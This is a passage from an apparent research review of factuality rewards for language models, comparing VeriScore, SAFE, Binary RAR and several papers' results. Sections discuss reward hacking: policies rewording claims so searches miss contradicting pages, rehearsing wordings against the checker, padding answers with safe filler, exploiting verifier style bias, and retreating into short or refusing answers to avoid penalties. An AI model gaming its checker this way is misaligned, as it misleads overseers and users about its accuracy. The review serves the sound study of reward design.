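VeriScore gives the policy the most direct influence over the search, because it uses the claim as the query. The extractor may reword the policy's sentence, but it will probably keep the names and dates.

SAFE has a model read the claim and then write the search queries, five per fact according to Zhao and colleagues. This model can ignore odd phrasing and search for "Mary I date of birth", so the policy's wording should matter less. But Zhao and colleagues found that the search results often repeated each other. In one case, repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

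Binary RAR, the contradiction reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, collects its pages before training. It searches Google for a reference answer to each prompt and stores up to ten of the resulting pages. The policy's wording can't add a page to this store, but it does affect which parts the verifier reads. The system uses the whole answer as a query and picks the eight best-matching chunks of 512 tokens. It ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword formula:

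score(q, d) = Σ idf(w) · f(w, d) · (k + 1) / (f(w, d) + k · L)

The sum runs over the words w in the query q, and f(w, d) counts how often w occurs in chunk d. The weight idf(w) is larger for words that few chunks contain, k limits how much repeated words raise the score, and L adjusts for the chunk's length. BM25 treats "1515" and "1516" as unrelated words. If a claim falsely says Mary was born in 1515, the year adds nothing to the score of a chunk that gives her correct birth year, 1516, but it raises the score of a chunk about some other event of 1515.

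The next table shows three wordings of the false claim that Mary was born in 1515. The entries are expectations based on each system's design, not results of actual searches.

| Wording | VeriScore | SAFE | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary I of England was born in 1515" | Standard biographies, which give 1516 | The same biographies | The passage on her birth, which gives 1516 |
| "Mary Tudor was born in 1515" | Some pages about her aunt of the same name, who married in 1515 | Biographies of the right Mary, if the query writer identifies her | Possibly a passage on the aunt's wedding, if a stored page mentions it |
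| "The Princess Mary was born in the year of our Lord 1515" | Possibly transcribed Tudor records that agree | Standard biographies, if the query writer uses modern wording | Probably the passage on her birth |

A search could find sources that agree with the third wording because the English year then began on 25 March, so a birth in February 1516 by modern reckoning was dated 1515.

The wording that earns the most reward depends on the reward rule. Under a support rule, the policy needs a query that finds agreeing pages. Under a contradiction rule, it only needs one that misses the contrary pages, since a claim isn't penalized if the search finds nothing against it. Binary RAR uses the whole answer as a query, which gives the policy a way to do this. Before training, Qwen3-8B made about 30 claims per biography, and all of them were checked against the same eight chunks. If the policy added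 several sentences on a well-documented subject, chunks about that subject could displace the only one that contradicts a doubtful claim.

### The same content in different words

*BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Kim and colleagues rewrote claims from FEVER, a dataset of statements based on Wikipedia sentences, in colloquial language. The share of relevant documents that the retriever found fell from 90.0% to 72.2%. A policy probably has less to gain from changing its wording than this drop suggests, because language models already write biographies in a formal style.

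Song and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in VeriScore when they examined 80 claims by GPT-4o, half accepted and half rejected. The accepted claims resembled encyclopedia prose and matched the search snippets in wording or meaning. The rejected ones typically combined facts that did not appear together in any snippet, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Length may also contribute, since Song and colleagues found long claims harder to verify. Claims from answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims. These comparisons don't hold the content fixed, so they can't separate the effect of style from that of subject.

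*SUCEA* (2025) presents a method for checking claims that people wrote to fool fact-checking systems by avoiding the words used in the evidence. The method searches once, shows the results to a language model, and asks the model to reword the claim so that a second search works better. The rewording is meant to help a fact-checker find the truth, but a policy could reword its own statements in the same way.

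Wording can also change the verdict when the evidence stays the same. In *Self-Adaptive Paraphrasing and Preference Learning for Improved Claim Verifiability*, Wührl and Klinger (2024) gave a small verification model health claims together with the correct evidence. Its weighted F1, which measures how well its verdicts match the correct ones, was 0.46 on the original claims and 0.34 when the same claims appeared inside invented tweets. No search took place, so the drop came entirely from how the model handled the text.

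Vocabulary shared with the evidence might sway a verifier in particular. *Get Your Vitamin C!* (2021) describes a fact-checking dataset whose annotators were told to avoid copying exact phrases from the evidence. Otherwise, supported claims would have shared many more words with the evidence than refuted ones, and a model could have learned to count matching words. The researchers took this risk seriously, but their precaution doesn't show how much current verifiers depend on word overlap.

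### When the query leans one way

Using a claim as the search query may favour pages that agree with it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a slanted search changes the verdict. They used HerO, a fact-checking system that has a model write imaginary articles about a claim, then searches for text similar to them. For each of 500 real-world claims, they had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. The claim stayed the same, so only the search differed.

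The slant had a large effect on the evidence but a much smaller one on the verdicts. Only 42% of the documents that either the supporting or the refuting version retrieved were retrieved by both. With supporting articles, the share of claims judged "supported" rose from 28.4% to 32.4%, and with the other two versions no category moved by more than 0.8 points.

The supporting slant was weaker than intended because Llama refused to write one or more of the supporting articles for 94 of the claims. Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. One false claim about a US politician received three different verdicts across the versions. Some of that variation may be chance, since *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that repeating an identical request can change the verdict. Even so, four points is small next to the 23-point gain in precision that Chen and colleagues report for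 their trained model. If VeriScore were about as stable as HerO, slanted searches alone could explain only a small part of that gain.

A checker that chooses its own queries, as SAFE does, may still frame its searches around the claim. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question about a fictional world and a keyword search over 19 to 29 short documents. The models could search or open documents up to eight times in total. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer. The next table shows how much that suggestion reduced accuracy and the share of trials in which the model found any counter-evidence.

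| Model | Fall in finding counter-evidence (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 15.2 |

Three other models, all from Anthropic, showed almost no change in either measure. The two GPT models may have repeated the suggested answer in their queries, and a keyword search would then return documents that mention it. For the last three models in the table, the searches still found counter-evidence, but accuracy fell anyway, so a neutral query would not be enough to make every model a fair checker. But the models were asked to answer a question, and a verifier told to test a claim might be more sceptical.

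People can have the same difficulty. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Could training find such wordings?

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 50% chance of being supported, and a different phrasing would raise that chance to 70%. Rephrasing one claim adds only 0.01 to expected precision. If the verdicts are independent, precision varies between answers by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the improvement would be hard to detect with GRPO. Using the better phrasing for all 20 claims adds 0.2, which is much easier to detect.

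A policy is therefore more likely to learn general habits, such as short sentences, full names and an encyclopedic tone, than a special wording for one fact. Some of these habits would also help readers. A full name makes a claim clearer as well as easier to search for, so a change in style is not in itself evidence of gaming.

Wührl and Klinger come closest to a direct demonstration, because they also trained a model to write for a particular fact-checker. Llama 3 extracted the health claim from each tweet, and the fact-checker judged it against the correct evidence. The researchers compared two versions of each claim and preferred the one that led to the correct verdict, or to the more confident verdict if both were correct. They trained Llama on these pairs with DPO, then repeated the process.

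The verifier's F1 rose from 0.40 to a peak of 0.43. Average length fell from 41 words in the tweets to 14.9 after two rounds, shorter than the original human-written claims. The wording hardly changed after that. Wührl and Klinger suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented further changes, and they propose removing it to see which features of a claim the model would exploit.

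This shows that feedback from a checker can change how a model words a claim. But the training rewarded correct verdicts, including correct refutations, whereas a model gets a factuality reward only when the checker finds support for a claim or finds no contradiction. The evidence was also fixed, so the model's wording could not affect what a search returned. The gain was small, since prompting the untrained model to extract the core claim also scored 0.43.

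The one relevant observation from training with a search-grounded reward comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. It reports that when the verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias towards certain response styles. That bias is in how the verifier scores an answer, so the result doesn't show that the policy's wording changed what the search found.

### Policies that search for themselves

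The policies in most of these experiments write from memory. A policy that can search has more ways to satisfy the checker. *WebGPT* (2021), an early example, used human feedback to train a model that answered questions with a browser. Such a model could gather only the sources its graders will find convincing.

With an automatic checker, the policy could also rehearse. It could search for a draft sentence, look at the results, and reword the sentence if they don't agree. Suppose each wording of a true claim has a 50% chance of finding support, and each wording of a false claim has a 10% chance. If the policy can try three wordings and the chances are independent, they rise to

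1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 for the true claim

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 for the false claim

Both claims benefit, but the false one gains proportionally more. Before rehearsal, support is five times as likely for the true claim as for the false one, and afterward it is about three times as likely. In practice, searches for different wordings would often return the same pages, which would make both gains smaller.

A policy's errors can match the checker's even if the policy hasn't learned any strategy. In another test by Xiao and Yu, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong answer's document first made nine of the ten models clearly more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. If the policy and the checker use the same search engine, a misleading page that ranks first may supply both the policy's claim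 and the checker's evidence for it.

Search could also make a policy more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model could look up details it is unsure of and inspect the results before answering, but they leave this for future work. The policy in their experiments could not search.

### Why a different verifier is only a partial check

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against VeriScore could fit their model to that system's quirks. To reduce this risk, they used different models for training and final evaluation, and they call this partial evidence against overfitting. The next table compares their set-up with the VeriScore baseline in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

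| Part of the grader | Chen and colleagues: training | Evaluation | *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, VeriScore run: training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| Verifier | Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Source of evidence | Google snippets | Google snippets | Stored web pages | Passages about the subject of the prompt |
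| Basis for retrieval | The claim | The claim | The claim | The subject of the prompt |

In the first set-up, changing the verifier can show whether the policy learned to exploit mistakes that only Llama 3.3 makes, but not whether it learned wordings that attract agreeing snippets. The second verifier would receive much the same snippets and could correctly conclude that they support the claim. A stronger verifier doesn't solve this problem if the claim is still the search query, as it was when Luo and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-5. Human checking with independent searches would be a better test, but Chen and colleagues did no human checking because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per answer.

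The second set-up is more informative because the evaluation retrieved passages by subject, so a claim's wording should have had little influence on the evidence. Training on VeriScore still lowered the average hallucination rate on long answers, from 61.9% to 40.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 46.9% for Qwen3-4B. Gains of this size evidently don't depend on using the claim as a query. They could still come partly from vaguer claims, or from a style that language-model verifiers in general tend to accept.

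## What does a gain in precision cost in detail and relevance?

Researchers have to measure precision, detail and relevance on the same answers to tell whether a gain in precision has removed useful content. Chen and colleagues measured all three for Llama 3.1 8B while studying whether the long reasoning that helps models with mathematics could also make them more factual. They also trained the model on several versions of their reward, which shows what each part contributes.

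### The three-term reward

As the section on off-topic claims explained, a correctly formatted answer scores

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

The first term of the reward is smoothed precision. The second term rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each further supported claim adds less. The first supported claim adds 0.69λ and the thirty-first adds 0.03λ, where λ is the weight on the detail term. A response that doesn't follow the required layout of reasoning first and then the answer scores −1.

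The relevance term, μ · J, depends on a judge, the original Llama model. The judge writes its own answer to the question and compares it with the policy's answer. J is 1 only if the judge picks the policy's answer as the better one. The judge's instructions are to disregard length and not to check facts.

Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1 whenever they used the relevance term, and tried 0.01 and 0.1 for λ. The table shows how much changes to an answer with 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims affect its reward.

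| Change | Precision term | Detail term, λ = 0.01 | Detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove five unsupported claims | +0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| Add ten supported claims | +0.053 | +0.003 | +0.028 |
| Add ten claims, five of them supported | −0.045 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

Winning the judge's preference adds 0.1, about as much as removing five unsupported claims. The detail term is small by comparison. Even with the larger weight, adding claims to this answer is not worthwhile if they have a 50% chance of being supported.

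### Training in stages

Chen and colleagues first looked for factual questions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the language model they used to sort the prompts let through many poor ones. They instead had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions, showing it WildChat prompts as examples of what people ask and LongFact prompts as examples of questions that need factual knowledge. Most of the published samples ask how something works, such as how anti-reflective coatings reduce glare. General statements are appropriate answers to such questions, so the training prompts may have encouraged a style less suited to biographies.

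The supervised stage used 3,000 of the questions. The model learned to imitate answers generated from a prompt with instructions to include as many specific details as possible. But the prompt's worked examples also showed how to handle doubt. In one, the reasoning leaves unsettled how many demonstrators died before the Haymarket riot of 1886 and ends with "I'll just mention multiple casualties". So the model may have learned to replace uncertain details with vaguer ones before training with the reward began.

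From the supervised model, they trained two others on the remaining questions. One used DPO on about 3,700 length-matched pairs. The other, the main model, used GRPO with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward had no detail term. Extracting and verifying claims during the GRPO run used 32 Nvidia H100 processors, as many as updating the policy.

The table gives averages over six benchmarks. To measure the win rate, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one that followed the instruction better. Chen and colleagues report the number of supported claims instead of F1@K because they consider K a semi-arbitrary constant.

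| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50 by definition |
| Supervised training | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO recovered the claims lost in supervised training and raised precision further, but in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its answers won far less often than the original model's. GRPO reached almost the same precision as DPO, with more supported claims and a win rate above 50%.

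This comparison does not isolate the effect of online training, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, whereas the GRPO reward also included the judge's preference. They also trained one GRPO model on the precision term alone, which makes a fairer comparison with DPO. That model's win rate was 43.5%, so about six points of the 16.6-point gap in win rate between DPO and the main model can be attributed to online training and about eleven to the relevance term.

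Results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. In LongFact, the model writes several paragraphs about an object or concept. Factory-Hard comes from a set of difficult prompts that people have checked. The table compares the original model with the main GRPO model.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
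| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |

The original model's six counts of supported claims average 24.1, but the paper's figure is 23.5, so the overall increase may be 20% instead of the reported 23%.

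On LongFact and FAVA, precision rose by about 20 points while the number of supported claims hardly changed, as expected if the model left out unsupported claims and kept supported ones. Factory-Hard accounts for about two fifths of the total increase in supported claims and is the only benchmark where the win rate fell below 50%. There, the trained 8-billion-parameter model made nearly twice as many supported claims as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 10.9. The smaller model is unlikely to know more about these subjects. It may have recalled more by reasoning first, but a simpler explanation is that many of its claims were easier to support.

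The paper's example answers show both good and bad changes after training. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model gives a false founder and founding date and invents a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model omits the founder and the number of visits, gives the correct founding year and adds the street address. But it states both the year and the address twice, and it includes sentences that would fit almost any large hospital, such as the claim that the hospital has adapted to its city's needs.

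### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues trained five GRPO models from the same supervised model, changing only the reward.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
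| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table, but its answers won least often. Neither measure depends on the question, so safe filler can raise both while making the answers worse.

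The counts fit this explanation. Adding the detail term to the precision reward produced 8.3 more supported claims and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. If the model kept its earlier claims and added new ones, about 95% of the new claims were supported, compared with 75% of the earlier ones. The new reward could not have taught the model more facts, so the additions were probably the general statements that Chen and colleagues noticed in these answers.

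It is less clear how the detail term had such a large effect. With λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. The detail term might have pushed the policy towards longer answers early on, after which the precision term rewarded the safe statements that filled them. The two runs might also have differed partly by chance, since the table has only one result for each reward and no estimate of variation between runs. In either case, the model trained on precision alone had not found the highest-scoring way to answer, since the model trained with the detail term had higher precision on the benchmarks.

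Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate from 36.9% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by six points and the number of supported claims by nine. Part of this decline probably doesn't hurt the reader, because the claims that disappeared were disproportionately general. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the relevance term in their shortened reproduction, but they trained for too few steps for the result to be strong evidence against the term.

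With all three terms in the reward, Chen and colleagues describe a controlled trade-off in which a larger λ gives more detail but slightly lower precision and a lower win rate. Putting the benchmark averages into the reward formula gives a rough check. With λ = 0.1, the model's extra claims add more to the reward than the other two terms take away, for a net gain of about 0.03 over the main model, so the reward can explain why it wrote 44.2 supported claims. With λ = 0.01, the extra detail adds about 0.001 and the other two terms reduce the reward by about 0.01, so the main model would have scored higher on that reward than the model trained on it. The benchmarks use different prompts and judges from training, so this doesn't rule out a real effect of the smaller weight, but the difference between those two models could easily be noise.

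### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues say that optimizing only for factuality shortened their model's answers, which seems to conflict with their results. Under the precision term alone, total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Those answers may have been somewhat shorter, but they were not less detailed by the paper's own measure. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy and gives no claim counts for the runs in which answers shrank.

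If the earlier runs used plain precision, the smoothed denominator may have removed the most extreme shortcut, answering with a single safe claim. But the effect of smoothing is probably too small to explain why the number of claims grew. For an answer with 75% precision, going from 20 claims to 40 raises the smoothed score by only 0.017.

The supervised starting point may matter more. Supervised training had already cut supported claims to 17.5, so online training began with a model that was producing fewer than it could. That model had also been trained on long, structured answers, so it would rarely have sampled a one-sentence reply for GRPO to reinforce. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning and answers both grew sharply early in GRPO training and then levelled off. In an earlier run that skipped the supervised stage, they could have become shorter instead.

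The low win rate suggests that the model, with many of its claims still unsupported, could raise its precision by adding statements more likely to be supported than its average claim, as well as by cutting doubtful ones. The same incentive could therefore lead to shorter answers in one training run and padded answers in another, depending on which kind the model happened to sample first.

### A run that did lose detail

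Wang and colleagues saw the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues warned about. Wang and colleagues used their own all-or-nothing reward and, unlike Chen and colleagues, no supervised stage. For the versions that graded only the final answer, the table shows the average number of claims per answer on 100 LongFact prompts, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims correct (%) |
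|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 89.9 → 96.2 |
| MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 | 84.7 → 90.5 |

Qwen3-4B lost about five correct claims for every incorrect one it removed, and MiMo-7B lost between two and three. For Qwen, this helps the reader only if a false claim does more than five times as much harm as a true one does good. Both models already answered these questions fairly accurately, so filtering could remove few errors and risked losing many correct claims.

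When answers got shorter despite the reward's penalty for thin content, Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. One gave a reward of 1 if a judge, who was supposed to ignore accuracy, found the answer more informative than the original model's answer. This did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway. The relevance term in the Meta study, which also relied on a judge's preference, did not add detail either. Supported claims went from 30.0 to 29.0 when Chen and colleagues added it to the precision term.

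The other remedy rewarded the ratio of the number of claims in the answer to the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. It made answers more detailed but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. In the Meta study, however, the heavy detail weight added 15 supported claims and lowered precision by only one point. This could be because the detail term used by Chen and colleagues counts only supported claims, while the ratio used by Wang and colleagues counts every claim, so a fabrication raises it as much as a fact. Other differences between the experiments could also have contributed.

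Wang and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the application. A reward fixes that balance during training, through weights such as λ and μ. The method in *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set it for each answer by requesting a share of correct facts, c. Its training examples remove only as much low-confidence content as each requested level requires, so that the model learns to drop its least certain details first. The method gave more informative answers than the baselines at the same level of factuality. Even with c set to 1, however, just 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none of the baselines' answers.

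### What a win rate leaves out

In a summary for the ICML conference, Chen and colleagues write that their method improves accuracy without making answers overly brief or unhelpful. The evidence for helpfulness is the 54.4% win rate against an 8-billion-parameter model that gets many facts wrong. This shows that the judge did not find the answers worse than that model's, but it doesn't show that they are good. The margin is also small on most benchmarks. On FAVA, the win rate was 51.3%, and with 141 prompts, chance alone could move it by about eight points in either direction.

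A win rate can also stay high when factuality gets worse. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length.

| Models compared | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate of the reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 51.4 → 38.3 | 21.9 → 27.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0 → 44.7 | 30.7 → 27.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and had lower precision. Its win rate was about the same as that of the model Chen and colleagues trained for factuality. On Factory-Hard, QwQ and Qwen 2.5 made almost the same number of supported claims (8.8 and 8.9). QwQ's precision was only 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5, but GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time.

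The judge evidently responded to something other than correct facts, perhaps organization, tone or apparent thoroughness. The win rate is therefore also an uncertain measure of relevance, since a policy could win more comparisons just by presenting the same content better.

Some later work gives the judge a narrower role. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training and uses a preference model only as an auxiliary reward for readability and general quality. It also penalizes excessive length to discourage padding.

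Human readers could mark which supported claims help to answer the question, whether a vague statement has replaced a useful detail, and which accepted claims are false. Chen and colleagues left out human checking because of the cost, but at their estimate of $4 per answer, checking both models' answers to 100 prompts would cost about $800.

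## Does an all-or-nothing reward resist gaming?

Precision scores and graded ratings give partial credit, so a policy can gain from any change that raises the score even slightly. Binary RAR, the reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gives an answer 0 if anything in it contradicts the retrieved pages and 1 otherwise. In the paper's experiments, it reduced false claims more than a VeriScore reward did, with less harm to general answer quality. It largely removes the incentive to add filler, but it still favours saying less.

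### One check for the whole answer

Binary RAR checks answers against web pages stored before training. The researchers took prompts from WildChat and kept those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts and for which they found at least three usable pages. WildChat's recorded answers came from OpenAI models, so the reference answers used to find the pages probably did too.

In each training step, the policy generates eight answers to each of 16 prompts. For each answer, the verifier, Qwen3-32B, is given the prompt, the whole answer and the eight best-matching chunks together. It returns 0 if the answer clearly contradicts the chunks, for example with a wrong date or name, and 1 otherwise.

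The verifier has instructions not to treat an omission as an error and to pass information that the documents don't contain. This is looser than the paper's definition of a correct answer, which requires evidence for everything in the answer. Because the system skips claim extraction, it processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

### The case against partial credit

The researchers argue that a binary score resists gaming because a stylistic change alone doesn't raise it. The same reasoning applies to filler. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and the documents contradict two of them. Adding ten safe filler claims would raise its share of uncontradicted claims from 0.90 to 0.93, but its binary reward would stay at 0 unless the filler pushed the contradicting passages out of the eight chunks. An answer without contradictions already has a reward of 1, which filler can't raise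 and might lower.

GRPO can make partial credit more harmful because the version in this paper divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. Suppose a verifier rates eight equally accurate answers on a scale of 0 to 10 and gives the most polished one a 9 and the rest an 8. The polished answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single passing answer among seven failures would get under the binary reward. A one-point preference for a style can therefore affect training as much as the difference between passing and failing.

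The ICML version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical claim, that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the standard solution for maximizing a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π* is the ideal policy, π_ref is the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing answer has the same reward, so the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model is twice as likely to give one passing answer as another, the ideal policy is too. A graded reward would instead shift probability toward whichever answer scored slightly higher.

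### Why shorter answers still pass more often

Even if training preserves the distribution of passing answers, answers can get shorter, because long answers contain more claims that could be contradicted. The table shows how often an answer would pass if each claim independently had the same chance of avoiding a contradiction.

| Claims in the answer | 99% per claim | 95% per claim | 70% per claim |
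|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 0.08% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.002% |

If errors are independent, each added claim multiplies the answer's chance of passing by the claim's own chance of avoiding a contradiction, so adding a claim can never raise the expected reward. Under plain precision, a claim that is safer than the answer's average does raise it. The binary rule also favors vaguer wording, since "born in Norway" is harder to contradict than "born in Oslo". But real errors tend to cluster, because a model that knows one person well and another badly will make most of its errors about the second. The more errors cluster, the less an answer's length affects its chance of passing.

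Suppose the reference model gives 20-claim answers 90% of the time and five-claim answers 10% of the time. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, five-claim answers make up 19% of the answers that pass. If the chance is 70%, they make up 96%. The ideal policy could therefore keep the distribution of passing answers intact and still give short answers to almost every question about an obscure subject.

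The all-or-nothing reward doesn't keep answers long, so this method relies on the KL penalty to do that. In theory, the penalty is small. If the reference model gives five-claim answers only 1% of the time, a policy that always gives them has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6. With β = 0.003, the penalty is 0.014, while going from 20 claims to five adds 0.42 to the expected reward if each claim has a 95% chance of passing. Real training also changes wording throughout an answer, which increases the divergence, and it stops before the policy reaches the optimum. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given β is large enough.

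In the paper's ablation, the policy exploited the reward by giving overly short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001. This lowered its hallucination rate, but also its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to general requests. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The value listed for the main Qwen3-8B run is also 0.001, yet that run kept its win rate. The value listed for Qwen3-4B is 0.003. The ablation may have used the smaller model, in which case a β that is safe for one model can be too low for another.

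Two other experiments are consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their all-or-nothing reward and no KL penalty, the model made about half as many correct claims on LongFact. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instead tested a reward for faithfulness to retrieved documents. Plain GRPO shortened Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 73.5 words to 13.7, while adding a KL penalty kept them at 60.0. But with the penalty, refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and the answers became emptier, so keeping answers long did not prevent every shortcut. Without the penalty, a Llama model ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." and earned a reward of 99.8, although only 0.5% of its answers matched the reference.

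### What Binary RAR changed in Qwen3

The next table compares Qwen3-8B before and after three kinds of training tested in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. WildHallucination contains questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a judge model to evaluate responses. The ten-benchmark average includes mathematics and programming.

| Measure | Before | DPO | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
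|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies (%) | 76.2 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucination (%) | 47.6 | 39.8 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Average hallucination rate (%) | 61.9 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.6 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR's factuality lead over VeriScore comes almost entirely from biographies. The two differ more on AlpacaEval, where VeriScore training lowered the score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR training lowered it by 0.8, a drop small enough to be chance. For Qwen3-4B, the larger difference was in factuality. Binary RAR's average hallucination rate was clearly lower (37.7%, against 46.9% for VeriScore), while its lead on AlpacaEval was smaller (43.0 against 38.4).

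The biographies got shorter, falling from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6. Incorrect claims fell 76%, from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims fell only 2%, from 8.8 to 8.6. By the earlier test, this is filtering rather than omission, and it is more selective than any of the preference-training runs described above except Tian and colleagues' Wikipedia-based one.

These totals imply that 37% of the remaining claims were incorrect, lower than the 45.8% in the table. The table's figure can be higher because it averages per-answer rates, which gives a two-claim biography the same weight as a 30-claim one. The gap suggests that some biographies had few claims, most of them wrong.

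The evaluation was stricter than the reward because it counted a claim as correct only if passages about the subject supported it. If the policy had mainly learned to invent details that no page contradicts, the number of incorrect claims should not have fallen so far. Putting "may" in front of doubtful claims probably can't explain the fall either, since the extractor was instructed to extract the underlying fact from hedged sentences in most cases. But the counts don't show whether the 8.6 correct claims were as specific as the original 8.8.

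### Selective refusal

On short questions, Binary RAR gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer that the documents contradict. If the documents contradict every wrong answer, the earlier formula for refusals gives a threshold of 1, so refusing earns at least as much as answering, however confident the model is. KnowRL's threshold was lower, at most two thirds, and four of its five runs still collapsed into refusal.

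Qwen3-8B did not collapse. The table shows its results when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. PopQA contains questions about subjects of varying popularity, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The shares of correct answers and the refusal rates before training were calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
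| Refused | 8% → 55.2% | 1% → 27.5% |
| Correct | 20% → 18% | 49% → 44% |
| Wrong | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

For each correct answer it lost, the model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers on PopQA and about five fewer on GPQA. The GPQA tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good, which is a modest requirement for most uses.

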